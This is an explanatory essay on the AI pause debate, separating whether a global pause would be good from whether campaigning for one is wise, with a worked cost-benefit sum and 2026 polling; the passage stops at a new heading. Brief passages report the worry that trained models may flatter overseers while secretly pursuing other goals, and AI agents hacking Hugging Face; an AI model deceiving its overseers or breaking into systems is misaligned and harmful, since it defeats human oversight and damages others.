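# Endorsing a global AI pause and endorsing advocacy for one

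## Two separate questions: is a pause good, and is campaigning for it wise?

A global AI pause is a proposed halt to the development of more capable frontier AI that every country able to develop it would agree to and enforce. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which in 2026 come mostly from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The idea of a pause reached a wide public in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. People who work on AI risk have disagreed ever since about both whether a pause would make the world better off and whether anyone should campaign for one. Some think a pause would be good but that nobody should campaign for it.

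One of these is a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, who gave both answers in a public online discussion in 2025. The researcher works on making models more powerful, but called the world's approach to AI development "incredibly reckless". They thought a global moratorium on all aspects of AI capability progress, lasting a few decades, would be a substantial improvement on the status quo. They were about 70% confident of this, rising to 80% for a moratorium that began later, and were much less hopeful about one that left out hardware improvements and research into better algorithms. They would have preferred a controlled slowdown, by a factor of five to ten, with the option to pause kept open, because other threats to humanity's survival keep accumulating during a moratorium, as does the risk that one set of values becomes permanently entrenched.

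Yet the researcher did little to advocate such changes in 2025. The 70% was conditional on enough political will already existing, and the researcher expected a harmful backlash if governments imposed a halt that most voters hated. They wanted to prepare for a later push, after warning shots (visible AI incidents short of catastrophe) or a shift in public opinion. Meanwhile they kept their job. They thought it was valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, but counted speeding up AI as a downside of the work. The researcher said they would probably have quit if large fractions of the staff at rival companies had felt the same way.

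These views are consistent because the two questions compare different things. The 70% is a judgement about a world with a moratorium compared with one without. Deciding whether to campaign means comparing two courses of action, and that comparison has to include the cases where the campaign fails or leads to something weaker than campaigners asked for.

### What people are afraid of

The fear is mainly about control. AI companies train a model on data and then adjust it until it behaves as they want, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Researchers call the effort to make a system pursue what people intend alignment. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a blogger's survey of a debate hosted by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, describes an unresolved dispute over whether good behaviour in training shows that alignment has worked. Nora Belrose, who opposed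 a pause, took companies' success in getting models to refuse racist requests as a sign that alignment was going fairly well. Others replied that the same training could produce a system that says nice things to the people who have power over it while secretly having other goals.

Faster AI development makes the worry worse. If AI systems come to design their own successors (recursive self-improvement), people will have less time to notice a fault in one system before the next arrives. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable. But Scientific American reported that, according to the company in June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was blunter that September, predicting in posts quoted by Fortune (2026) that AI systems would soon surpass people,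 and would be able to break into any computer, transform a whole field in a night and gain "real power and resources".

Someone can take all this seriously and still not want a long pause. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but he thought a world without AI had a more than 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century, with synthetic biology the most likely cause of death. On those numbers, short, carefully designed pauses look attractive but a permanent ban does not. David Manheim, who had argued in the debate for a pause while governments set up a regulator, came away convinced that people disagreed mostly about predictions and very little about values. The optimists about alignment opposed pausing, and he thought most of the pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems are safe. If he is right, new evidence about alignment should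 shift people's views on whether a pause is good, whatever they think of campaigning for one.

### What a pause would stop and what it would leave running

Manheim was most surprised by how misleading the terms were, because many opponents had been rejecting something other than what supporters proposed. The participants did agree on an outline. Governments would ban the training of new models above some threshold, such as the computation used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A company already using GPT-4 to translate documents could continue to do so. Smaller models and new applications would remain legal or would be reviewed by a regulator resembling the US Food and Drug Administration. States would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips. They would put pressure on countries that stayed out by refusing to export such chips to them and by the usual diplomatic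 means.

It is harder to say whether a pause would cover research on chips and algorithms. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a broad pause in *We're Not Ready* (2023). If everyone shared his views of the risk, he wrote, regulation would halt general improvement of AI capabilities beyond the current state of the art, production of more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and any algorithmic innovation that could contribute significantly to those capability improvements.

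Most proposals have been narrower. Belrose pointed out that neither the 2023 letter nor the campaign group PauseAI asked for a halt to research on new chips, so computation could keep getting cheaper during a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computation a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately, and AI would advance in one jump when it might otherwise have advanced gradually. This stored-up potential is usually called compute overhang, and it may partly explain why the Anthropic researcher's estimate depended so heavily on what a moratorium would cover.

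A halt with gaps of that size, or one that leaves out major countries, is a partial pause. People who want a global pause can oppose a partial one or be unsure about it. Karnofsky wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately, but that he was less sure whether a partial pause would be good.

### What counts as advocacy

Pause advocacy is public effort to bring about a pause. The easiest form is signing an open letter. A researcher can also mention in passing on a podcast that it would be better if all the companies stopped, including their own employer. Other forms include meeting with legislators, running advertisements, protesting outside a company's offices, and resigning while publicly citing the race between companies as the reason. Donating to a protest group also counts, since it pays for other people to do these things.

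Arguing privately for a halt does not count, even if it is useful. The Anthropic researcher regularly told colleagues what they thought and did not think it did them much harm. Conditional statements are borderline cases. Another participant in the 2025 discussion wrote that racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) before anyone knows how to make it safe seemed "really bad", and wished that people could coordinate to avoid it. One reader took this as support for stopping the race even if that required substantial sacrifices. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind thought that someone strongly opposed to any government ban could have agreed with the same sentence.

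### The four combinations of answers

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, an American campaign group, supports both a pause and campaigning for one. In the 2023 debate, she argued for taking the case to the public. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, supplies many of the people who work on AI risk. As Alexander summarizes her argument, the movement has long preferred to deal with companies and regulators and has been less confident in its ability to run protests and advertisements, but the public in most Western countries dislikes AI and wants to stop it, so such a campaign has good prospects in a democracy. Elmore acted on this by leading protests at Meta's San Francisco office. Greg Colbourn, who founded a residence for effective altruists in England, also supports both, and says he left the movement over its "anti-Pause, pro-Anthropic stance".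 Some people who support both add that a loud call for a moratorium can slow the AI race and gain time even if no moratorium follows.

The Anthropic researcher belongs among the in-principle supporters, who think a global pause would be good but do not campaign for one now. Karnofsky's position in 2023 was close to this. Their grounds are of four kinds:

- **Feasibility:** the Google DeepMind researcher wrote that a ban might seem "nice in theory" but was not remotely achievable in politics, so that public support for likelier policies would do more good.
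- **Backlash:** the same researcher feared that public statements of this sort would lead senior people at the companies to see safety staff as radical troublemakers and to listen to them less.
- **Timing:** a participant who had signed the 2023 letter, and later thought it a bit premature, argued that early calls risk crying wolf and using up political will that a later pause would need.
- **Opportunity cost**, meaning what the same money, people or influence would have achieved in their best other use: *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant effort on restraint, but opposes a near-total shift of the AI safety community away from technical work.

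Critics reply that when people inside the companies stay quiet because they expect the world not to stop, they make that prediction come true, since world leaders look to them for a signal of danger.

Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) opposes both a global pause and campaigning for one. Belrose calls this opposition disjunctive, meaning it rests on two separate claims, either of which would be enough. The first is that a global pause that achieves its supporters' goals is unlikely ever to happen, because each country would gain so much by staying out or cheating. The second is that even if such a pause did happen, it would do more harm than good, because the global institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Someone who supports a pause in principle may well accept the first claim but has to reject the second. Proof that a treaty was achievable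 would therefore give that person a reason to start campaigning, but Belrose would still be opposed.

The tyranny claim is the more contested of the two. Alexander, citing the Kyoto agreement on climate change, thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship, since treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working. But a state can restrict a technology to protect its own power without any world government. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) points to the US government, which classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and tried for decades to keep strong encryption out of civilian hands so that it could go on eavesdropping.

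Opposition of this kind can also depend on the wording of the demand. In the 2025 discussion, an OpenAI employee said they would not support a pause on AI in general, because it would deprive people of benefits and let computing power accumulate, but would happily support a pre-emptive ban on dangerous superintelligence.

Many people who signed the 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* may have supported the campaign without wanting what it literally demanded. The letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and thousands of AI scientists, business people and other public figures signed it. Many participants in the debate held later that year were among them, yet the organisers could not find one person to argue for a pause of that type. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training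 run, so the halt would have stopped very little. By the end of it, chips would have improved, and any company or country that had ignored the request would have caught up. Alexander describes the letter as a watered-down compromise that people signed to show support for one or another of the positions it compromised between. This is one observer's reading of thousands of people's motives, but it fits the signer who later called the letter premature. That signer still signs letters in favour of rules that would make coordination easier, but doubts that pushing for an immediate pause is an effective way to get there.

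### The position in 2026

During 2026, attention moved towards making a pause possible. In June, Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, but according to Quartz (2026) it did not call for any single company to halt immediately. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, more than 1,000 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter about slowing down. Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) argues that coordination will take so long that people who wait until the last safe moment to begin it will be too late. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that until the hack he would have called a forced pause premature and the tools for imposing one poor. He considered preparing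 the option a separate and urgent task.

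## Say which pause you endorse, and estimate what a campaign would change

Of two people who say they support a pause, one may want every country able to build frontier AI to stop, while the other may want the United States to stop first and hope that the rest follow. A campaign for one kind of pause can also end in another. Anyone deciding whether to campaign should therefore first say which pause they want and which they would consider worse than no pause.

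### Global, unilateral, conditional and partial pauses

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) describes what a global pause might involve. Countries would cap the computation used in a training run, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. They would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The paper concludes that these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but that advances in AI could weaken them and the political will does not yet exist.

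PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty for all UN members to sign, with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs. The treaty would ban training any general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed, and if a guarantee proved impossible the ban would be permanent. A model counted as more powerful if it had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or seemed likely to outperform GPT-4. PauseAI also suggested considering limits on better chips and on publishing more efficient training methods, which partly answers Belrose's complaint about hardware. Many models in everyday use in 2026 are much more powerful than GPT-4, and PauseAI's charter (2026) now calls for a pause on "the most powerful AI systems" until binding international safety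 standards exist.

A unilateral pause is a halt by one company or country whether or not its rivals stop. A conditional pause is a commitment made now to halt later, and it is important to say on what condition. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty in which the condition is a level of danger. Countries would pause once AI safety institutes, the bodies that assess advanced systems, judged the risks unacceptable. David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at a round of pause protests, has proposed a pause that depends on what others do. Company leaders would agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

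These labels can overlap. A company that promises to stop if its own model fails a safety test has made a commitment that is both unilateral and conditional on danger, while a treaty with the same trigger would be global and conditional. Partial pauses vary even more. A treaty between the United States and China alone would be partial, but Elmore's *Pause World* counts it as an improvement and a strong base for a wider pause. A ban on large training runs that ignored chips and algorithms would also be partial, but it would risk compute overhang.

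### Shulman's case against an early halt by one country

Some of the clearest arguments about unilateral pauses come from an exchange in May 2025. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, argued that humanity could choose not to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most capable people in nearly every field. But he thought an immediate pause was neither feasible nor quite warranted yet. He preferred to build agreement now on which warning signs should trigger a coordinated worldwide halt, which is a conditional global pause. In support, he cited Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk for many years, as arguing that a pause helps only if it is universal or nearly so, and that other policies would achieve more with fewer downsides.

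Shulman replied that this summary had missed his most important argument, which concerns how much time the leading country will have when AI becomes really dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies are two years ahead of Chinese ones. The United States could then spend a year on safety work at the critical moment and still be ahead. Shulman called this spare time slack. If the United States pauses for two years now, with no agreement in place, it uses up slack that would have been more useful later. China catches up, and neither country can then stop without falling behind. Shulman thought that an early unilateral pause would do little to reduce risk while it lasted and would raise the risk of catastrophe afterwards.

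He wrote that Washington and Beijing both have the power to stop their own companies from recklessly building AI that could overthrow the government, if they believed the danger was serious. He supported international agreements to use that power together, with steps to assure each side that the other was complying. But he expected that governments would need to be far more convinced of the danger to rein in their companies when they faced foreign competition than when they didn't. He compared the problem to nuclear disarmament. He is a "big fan" of agreements to shrink arsenals, but would not want NATO to destroy all its nuclear weapons at once and then face extortion by Russia and China. A country can make small cuts to show good faith because deterrence does not take many warheads, but giving up a lead in AI would be a much greater sacrifice.

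Sharpe's post also drew a reply to Shulman from a commenter called Larks, who agreed that a unilateral pause could tighten the race but described three ways in which it might not:

- The country that carries on gains such a commanding lead that it has more slack than anyone had before.
- The other country sees less reason to hurry and pauses too.
- The other country slows down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling the leader's chips.

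Larks suggested imagining that China had credibly paused on its own, asking how good that would be, and then seeing how many of the reasons also applied to an American pause. Shulman answered that he had been talking about expectations. He thought it possible, but less likely, that the rival would gain a commanding lead or match the pause. He thought the point about copying had some truth, but that the gap would still close on balance and most of the slowing would come early, when it is least valuable.

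Neither of them offered evidence beyond judgement, but their disagreement is partly about facts that somebody could study. If Chinese progress depends heavily on imitation, an American pause would shrink the lead by less than Shulman feared. Elmore believes it does. She wrote that competitors would no longer have American frontier research to follow and would take longer to reach the same insights themselves, so in her personal view unilateral pauses would make the world safer than no pause.

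Elmore and Shulman disagreed partly because they had different pauses in mind. Elmore takes "pause" to mean an international one, so she was surprised to find Shulman against pausing. He explained that he had been criticizing the 2023 open letter. Its proposed pause was nominally global, but at the time it would in practice have restrained only the leading American company, leaving Chinese developers free to catch up in chips and algorithms.

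### A global demand heard as a unilateral one

Scott Alexander thinks this sort of confusion has taken over most of the public debate. His *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter proposes that the United States and China negotiate a pause that each can verify. The opponent objects that China will race ahead while America pauses unilaterally. The supporter keeps explaining the proposal, and the opponent keeps repeating the objection in slightly different words, until somebody cuts the microphone.

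In between, Alexander's supporter tries to guess the opponent's real worry. China might refuse, but the supporter would still make the offer and prepare a framework for use after a warning shot. China might sign and then cheat, so each side would monitor the other's data centres, which the supporter thinks could be less intrusive than past nuclear monitoring. A pause might deprive people of AI's benefits, but existing chatbots would keep running, and the two governments could agree in advance on the conditions for starting the pause and winding it down. The supporter admits that several of these worries are reasonable and would be glad to discuss any of them.

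Alexander also quotes the leading advocates to show that they want a mutual pause. PauseAI says on its website that it is "primarily asking for an international pause" and that China must also sign the treaty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of stopping, writes in his book that the aim is for enough major powers to say they are willing to halt that no country loses out by agreeing. Krueger has pointed out that no step in his sequence involves a halt by the United States alone.

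Readers complained that Alexander had put up a straw man. He replied in *Open Thread 427* that he had acknowledged good objections, and that his complaint was that the debate rarely gets to them. His reply is fair about the proposals he quotes, but his claim that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause is a little too strong. A year earlier, Sharpe had asked Elmore whether a sentence on PauseAI's website, "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now," amounted to advocating unilateral pauses, even if the ideal was global. The sentence opens PauseAI's 2024 proposal, which then singles out the United States, and California in particular, as the place to start. In the next paragraph, PauseAI says the pause has to be global because nobody can expect countries or companies to give up their competitive advantage for long while others carry on.

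Elmore, whose PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI, answered that the sentence referred to everyone's moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever others do. She still regarded a pause by everyone, followed by agreed safety standards, as the ideal. PauseAI's leaders have since been more cautious on this point. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes agree that "pausing unilaterally is no long-term answer". So opponents who think a campaign wants a unilateral pause are usually wrong about its goal, but they may have read a real sentence about the first step. Someone who supports a pause in principle but fears the same thing can ask a campaign whether it would welcome a halt by one country if no treaty followed.

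### The partial pauses Karnofsky feared

In 2023, Karnofsky wanted the world to pause AI development but was unsure whether to advocate for a pause. In *We're Not Ready*, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and kept roughly to their course at the time. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years. Information security strong enough to protect the models could take years to build, and nobody could predict when the scientific breakthroughs that alignment needs would come, so even decades of hard work might not be enough.

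Karnofsky had not favoured a pause a few years earlier. By 2023, though, researchers could learn a great deal from existing systems, and he found it hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce a catastrophically dangerous one. Even a finished model might become dangerous later, because if thieves stole and spread its weights (the numbers that training produces), other people could keep improving it without paying for another large training run. He would have lifted the pause once developers could go somewhat further at negligible risk, and reimposed it before they went beyond that point. He thought this series of pauses and small advances might take decades.

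He worried that people would campaign for this and get something else. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. Governments might temporarily ban large training runs without restricting chips, algorithms or improvements to finished models. When that ban ended, or someone found a way round it, AI could advance far faster than it would have without a pause, and in a more intense international race. Compliance with a law full of loopholes would be effectively voluntary, so the people most worried about AI would obey it and leave the field while the least worried raced ahead. He thought the same could happen if the campaign produced no regulation at all, or rules that restricted the release of models but not their training.

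Karnofsky thought some partial pauses could be good. He thought an American law against training runs above roughly the current state of the art would probably be good if it had broad public support and lasted until scientists had a convincing way to put limits on the risk. He thought so even if enforcement was weak at first, there was no progress yet on international enforcement, and nothing slowed hardware or algorithms. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next party in power was likely to cancel it, enforcement was spotty, and hardware and algorithms kept advancing. He had little confidence in either judgement.

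The law that Karnofsky thought was probably good is close to the unilateral pause that Shulman warned about. Karnofsky hoped that other governments would see a moratorium in the leading country as a sign that the threat was serious and urgent, and that this would help bring about international enforcement. Shulman expected other countries to catch up. Two people who want the same treaty could therefore disagree about whether the same American law would do more good than harm.

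Karnofsky did not reach a settled view on whether he should prioritise advocacy for any particular policy. But he worried that others would mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition to things he supported. If many more people agreed with him than seemed to, he did not want to be "even a small obstacle" to what they might do together. He published his opinion for this reason, but did not go as far as campaigning. He also thought that at least someone should be trying to win a pause, partly because the attempt would show how far the public could be mobilised and which partial victories were likely.

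Karnofsky did promote a conditional policy, the responsible scaling policy, in which a company states in advance which dangerous capabilities would make it stop unless certain protections were ready. He expected this to attract people who would never join a campaign for an immediate halt. People who find catastrophic AI far-fetched can agree to stop if it appears, and so can people who think alignment research will keep up or who care most about staying ahead of other countries. He also expected the first attempts to have faults, but thought trying them out would help people design regulation. He thought regulation would still be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules.

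Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader, who largely shared the views in the first half of the essay, wondered how far these interests explained why Karnofsky favored company policies. The interests are a good reason to examine the argument about coalitions closely, but they do not refute it. Readers also disagreed about how clear Anthropic's policy was at the time. One said the policy made clear when the company would pause, and another replied that it left out how long a pause would last and what would end it. A conditional pause without those details postpones most of the argument until more money is at stake.

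### "It won't happen" and "it would go wrong"

People who support a global pause in principle often hold one of two similar-sounding views. Some say a pause would be good but won't happen. Others say it would be good if governments did it properly, but they wouldn't do it properly. Both groups may decline to campaign, but only the second expects a successful campaign to lead to a badly implemented pause.

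Someone who thinks a pause is merely unlikely expects a campaign to waste effort and perhaps cause some backlash, but thinks that the more political success it has, the better. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* makes this kind of objection. It treats a conditional, coordinated slowdown at the frontier as the serious version of the proposal, but calls it a "fragile assumption" that the world still has the political capacity to stop. Scher and colleagues similarly concede that the political will for their own treaty is missing, but they published it to give research and policy a direction.

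Someone who expects a pause to go wrong has more to fear from a successful campaign than from a failed one. If legislators respond to public pressure with a law full of loopholes, the campaign will have changed policy and made the world worse. This was Karnofsky's main worry. Making government action more likely could not relieve it, because his verdict depended on what governments did and how long it was likely to last.

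PauseAI has answers to some of these fears, including the fear that a pause would let less safety-minded companies catch up with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose founders worried about AI risk from the start. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* grants that this would be a fair concern about a pause of fixed length, but says that the group is asking for one that lasts until developers can prove that AI is safe. That works if the pause holds until then. Karnofsky feared that it would not hold, or that it would let through protections that looked good but were inadequate. However PauseAI words its demand, it cannot control what legislators and later governments do with it.

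The events of 2026 have made a halt easier to imagine, which weakens the objection that it won't happen and makes the kind of halt governments would impose more important. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* appeared after the attack on Hugging Face, when its writer thought a pause or slowdown of AI research seemed "pretty likely". The writer had entered a conversation with another researcher as an advocate of pausing and left it more wary of a pause. Someone whose only objection was that a pause was unlikely would not have moved in that direction.

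People can mistake a third answer for either of these. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, thought a world about to begin an international pause would be better than the actual one. If he could choose the date, he would have it begin in two years. He supported efforts to get closer to a pause, but hesitated to say "pause now" because some other policy might be much more effective. He called all of this very tentative. His hesitation is about timing and the best use of effort, so he could have it even if he thought a pause was achievable and likely to go well.

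You can find out which objection someone holds by asking how they would feel if the United States and China announced that they were about to sign a pause agreement. Someone who had thought an agreement unlikely would be delighted, while someone who expected it to go wrong would want to read the text first.

### A worked estimate

These considerations can go into one sum:

**Value of campaigning = (rise in the chance of a good pause × its value) − (rise in the chance of a bad partial pause × its harm) − backlash − opportunity cost**

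All estimates are in percentage points of the chance that things go well, meaning that humanity gets through the arrival of very advanced AI without a catastrophe. If a good pause would raise that chance from 50% to 80%, it is worth 30 points. Backlash here means only the harm the campaign itself causes.

The numbers here are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a good pause by half a percentage point and the chance of a bad partial pause by 2 percentage points, and that a bad partial pause would do 5 points of harm.

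| Term | Working | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Good pause | 0.5% × 30 | +0.15 |
| Bad partial pause | 2% × 5 | −0.10 |
| Backlash | assumed | −0.03 |
| Opportunity cost | assumed | −0.04 |
| **Total** | | **−0.02** |

On these figures, the campaign does slightly more harm than good. Suppose someone else accepts all the other numbers but thinks the campaign would raise the chance of a good pause by 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.5. The good pause then contributes 0.21, and the total becomes +0.04. That person should campaign and someone who holds the original estimate should not, even though both place the same enormous value on a good pause. Nobody can measure a political campaign's effect precisely enough to tell 0.5 from 0.7, so neither has grounds to accuse the other of not really wanting a pause.

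Of two people, the one who values a pause more can be the one who decides not to campaign for it. With the other three terms unchanged, someone who thinks a good pause is worth 60 points but that the campaign raises its chance by only 0.2 percentage points gets a total of −0.05. Someone who thinks it is worth 20 points and that the campaign raises its chance by a full percentage point gets +0.03.

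Starting from the total of −0.02, the sign flips if any one input moves past the following value while the others stay put:

| Input | Starting value | Campaigning breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of a good pause | 0.5% | about 0.57% |
| Value of a good pause | 30 points | 34 points |
| Rise in the chance of a bad partial pause | 2% | 1.6% |
| Harm of a bad partial pause | 5 points | 4 points |
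| Backlash | 0.03 points | 0.01 points |
| Opportunity cost | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |

The sum is most sensitive to the good pause, where changing either input by about 13% is enough to reverse the sum's sign. The partial pause term would have to change by 20%, opportunity cost would have to halve, and backlash would have to fall by two thirds. Other starting values could change this order. If the opportunity cost were 0.30, for example because the campaigner would otherwise be doing unusually valuable technical research, small disagreements about the partial pause would no longer affect the sign.

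A partial pause can also do good. Suppose half of the extra partial pauses were like Karnofsky's executive order and lost 5 points, while the other half were like his American law and gained 3. The average harm would then be only 1 point, the partial-pause term would shrink from 0.10 to 0.02, and the total would rise to +0.06. Someone who shares Shulman's view of an American halt would not make that change. Shulman also urged advocates to consider both success and failure, and to avoid intermediate goals that only slightly improve the odds of a global deal but make things much worse if it never comes. Such a goal adds a little to the chance of a good pause and a lot to the chance of a bad one. If a campaign for a unilateral halt added 0.6 percentage points to the chance of a good pause and 5 to the chance of a bad one, the total would be −0.14, even though it had made a good pause more likely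 than the campaign in the first table did.

### Filling in the numbers

Someone can be confident that a pause would be good without knowing how good it would be. The Anthropic researcher's 70% was a probability that a moratorium would improve on the status quo, so using it in the sum also requires estimates of how much a moratorium would help or harm. If there were a 70% chance that a moratorium added 50 points and a 30% chance that it subtracted 20, its value would be 35 − 6 = 29 points. Those point values are made up, and somebody with the same 70% but a greater fear of permanent tyranny could arrive at a much lower figure.

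The rise in the chance of a good pause should be an average over the possibilities, which can be very different from the most likely result. Suppose a campaign will probably add 0.2 percentage points but has a one in ten chance of benefiting from a surge of public alarm and adding 5. Its average effect is 0.68 points. With the other terms as before, the total is −0.11 using the most likely result and +0.03 using the average. Harm should be averaged in the same way, because a campaign that might benefit from such a surge might also push a government into a hasty, badly drafted ban.

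The same effect is easy to count twice. If a campaign turns one political party against a pause and so makes a pause less likely, that loss can reduce the first term or count as backlash, but not both. All the terms also have to describe the same act. A donor who pays for a hundredth of a campaign should compare other uses of the donation with the political effect of that donation, not of the whole campaign. A researcher considering whether to speak at one protest needs to estimate the effect of that speech, which might be tiny on the chance of a treaty but quite large on the researcher's standing at work.

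### What the sum leaves out

The sum leaves out some benefits that a campaign could have without winning a pause. Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI is fundamentally building a body of voters who care about catastrophic AI risk, which would help any serious safety policy. They chose the pause as the demand because a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options", and they would switch to a better option if one turned up. Someone who believes them should add a term for the campaign's effect on other good policies. In the first example, a benefit of 0.03 points would be enough to make the total positive. The sum should also give some credit for what others would learn from the attempt, which was part of Karnofsky's reason for wanting someone to try.

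The unit also measures only the chance of avoiding catastrophe. It leaves out how long people would wait during a pause for medicines or other benefits that AI might bring. A person who cares about those delays has to subtract their harm from the value of a good pause or give them a separate term. One campaigner's choice may also alter what others decide, as when colleagues take a well-known researcher's silence to mean that nobody serious wants a halt. The sum covers this influence only if the estimate of the campaign's effect includes it.

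Some reasons do not belong in this kind of calculation. Elmore's claim that everyone has a duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, regardless of what others do, does not depend on whether one refusal changes the outcome. Honesty is another such reason. A negative total may be a good reason for someone who endorses a global pause not to organise a protest, but it would not justify calling the pause a bad idea when a legislator asks. Karnofsky had no settled view on whether campaigning was worthwhile, but still thought he should say publicly what he would want the world to do.

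## Judge whether a pause can be won

Many people who support a pause in principle would put the first term of that sum, the rise in the chance of a good pause, close to zero. The Google DeepMind safety researcher who called a ban "nice in theory" in 2025 doubted that governments would adopt one. The researcher also thought that, even if some of the key people were persuaded, governments with a realistic level of competence would probably implement it badly, and did not think alignment was so hard that every other plan was doomed.

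The two doubts reinforce each other. A campaigner can answer the doubt about adoption by describing how a frightening incident could lead voters to demand a halt. But a legislature that acts in a panic may well pass a pause with many loopholes, so an event that makes a pause more likely can also make it worse. To answer the researcher fully, the campaigner has to show that governments could reach a pause that is both global and well designed.

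### What would happen if people tried

Political philosophers use "feasible" more precisely than people do in everyday argument. Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, which rule a goal out, from soft ones, such as institutions, economic interests and culture, which only make success less likely. A goal that breaks no hard constraint is feasible to some degree, and it is more feasible the more likely people would be to reach it if they tried.

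No law of nature forces anyone to train a larger model, so a global pause is feasible to some degree. Its feasibility depends on how likely it would be if people tried, whereas a forecast that it will not happen also includes the chance that hardly anyone tries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global pause by 2030 has a 1% chance at the present level of campaigning and a 10% chance if everyone who supports one in principle campaigned hard. Someone who gives the 1% as their reason for not campaigning is relying on a forecast based partly on people like them not campaigning.

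The 10% does not belong in the calculation either, because one person cannot make everyone else try. If it took ten thousand new campaigners to add those nine percentage points, each would add less than a thousandth of a point on average. So it matters a great deal who "we" are, because a president who tries to bring about a pause has very different prospects from a student.

### What voters want, and how much they care

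Americans have told pollsters for years that they want AI to slow down. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found 51% support for "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems", and YouGov found about 60% support for a six-month pause. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran on 24–28 September. In that survey, 64% said AI development in the United States was too fast, and 8% said it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

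Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults from the same month. In it, Americans wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it, and most also wanted the United States to outpace China.

The polling firm Data for Progress asked about an actual pause, in a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the proposal, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Data for Progress is a progressive firm, and respondents may have found a temporary pause that ends with a regulator much easier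 to accept than "stopping" AI. The bill would also be an American law, so it is closer to the unilateral pause that Shulman warned about than to a treaty. People who want to slow down and also stay ahead of China might reject that law on reflection but still accept a pause that bound both countries.

Support is also shallower than these majorities suggest. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, placing it eleventh of sixteen issues, while the economy came first with 84%. More supporters of Democratic candidates (54%) than of Republican ones (34%) called AI very important. Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac University they would be more likely to back a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues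 for voters, poll finds* (2026). Voters who mean this may still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

Voters also worry about different things than campaigners do. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. A smaller but still large share, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction. Politicians could satisfy much of this public by protecting jobs and improving computer security, without restricting frontier training.

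The most intense opposition to AI may be to data centres. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support data centres in their area, while 8% like them. Quinnipiac found that even among Republicans, 55% would oppose an AI data centre in their community. Local opposition can raise the industry's costs, but a company that loses one site can train the same model somewhere else.

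Most Americans would probably welcome a slowdown. It is much less clear that they would punish a politician who refused one, or that they would still want it after hearing what they would have to give up, since supporting a slowdown in a poll requires no sacrifice.

### Washington

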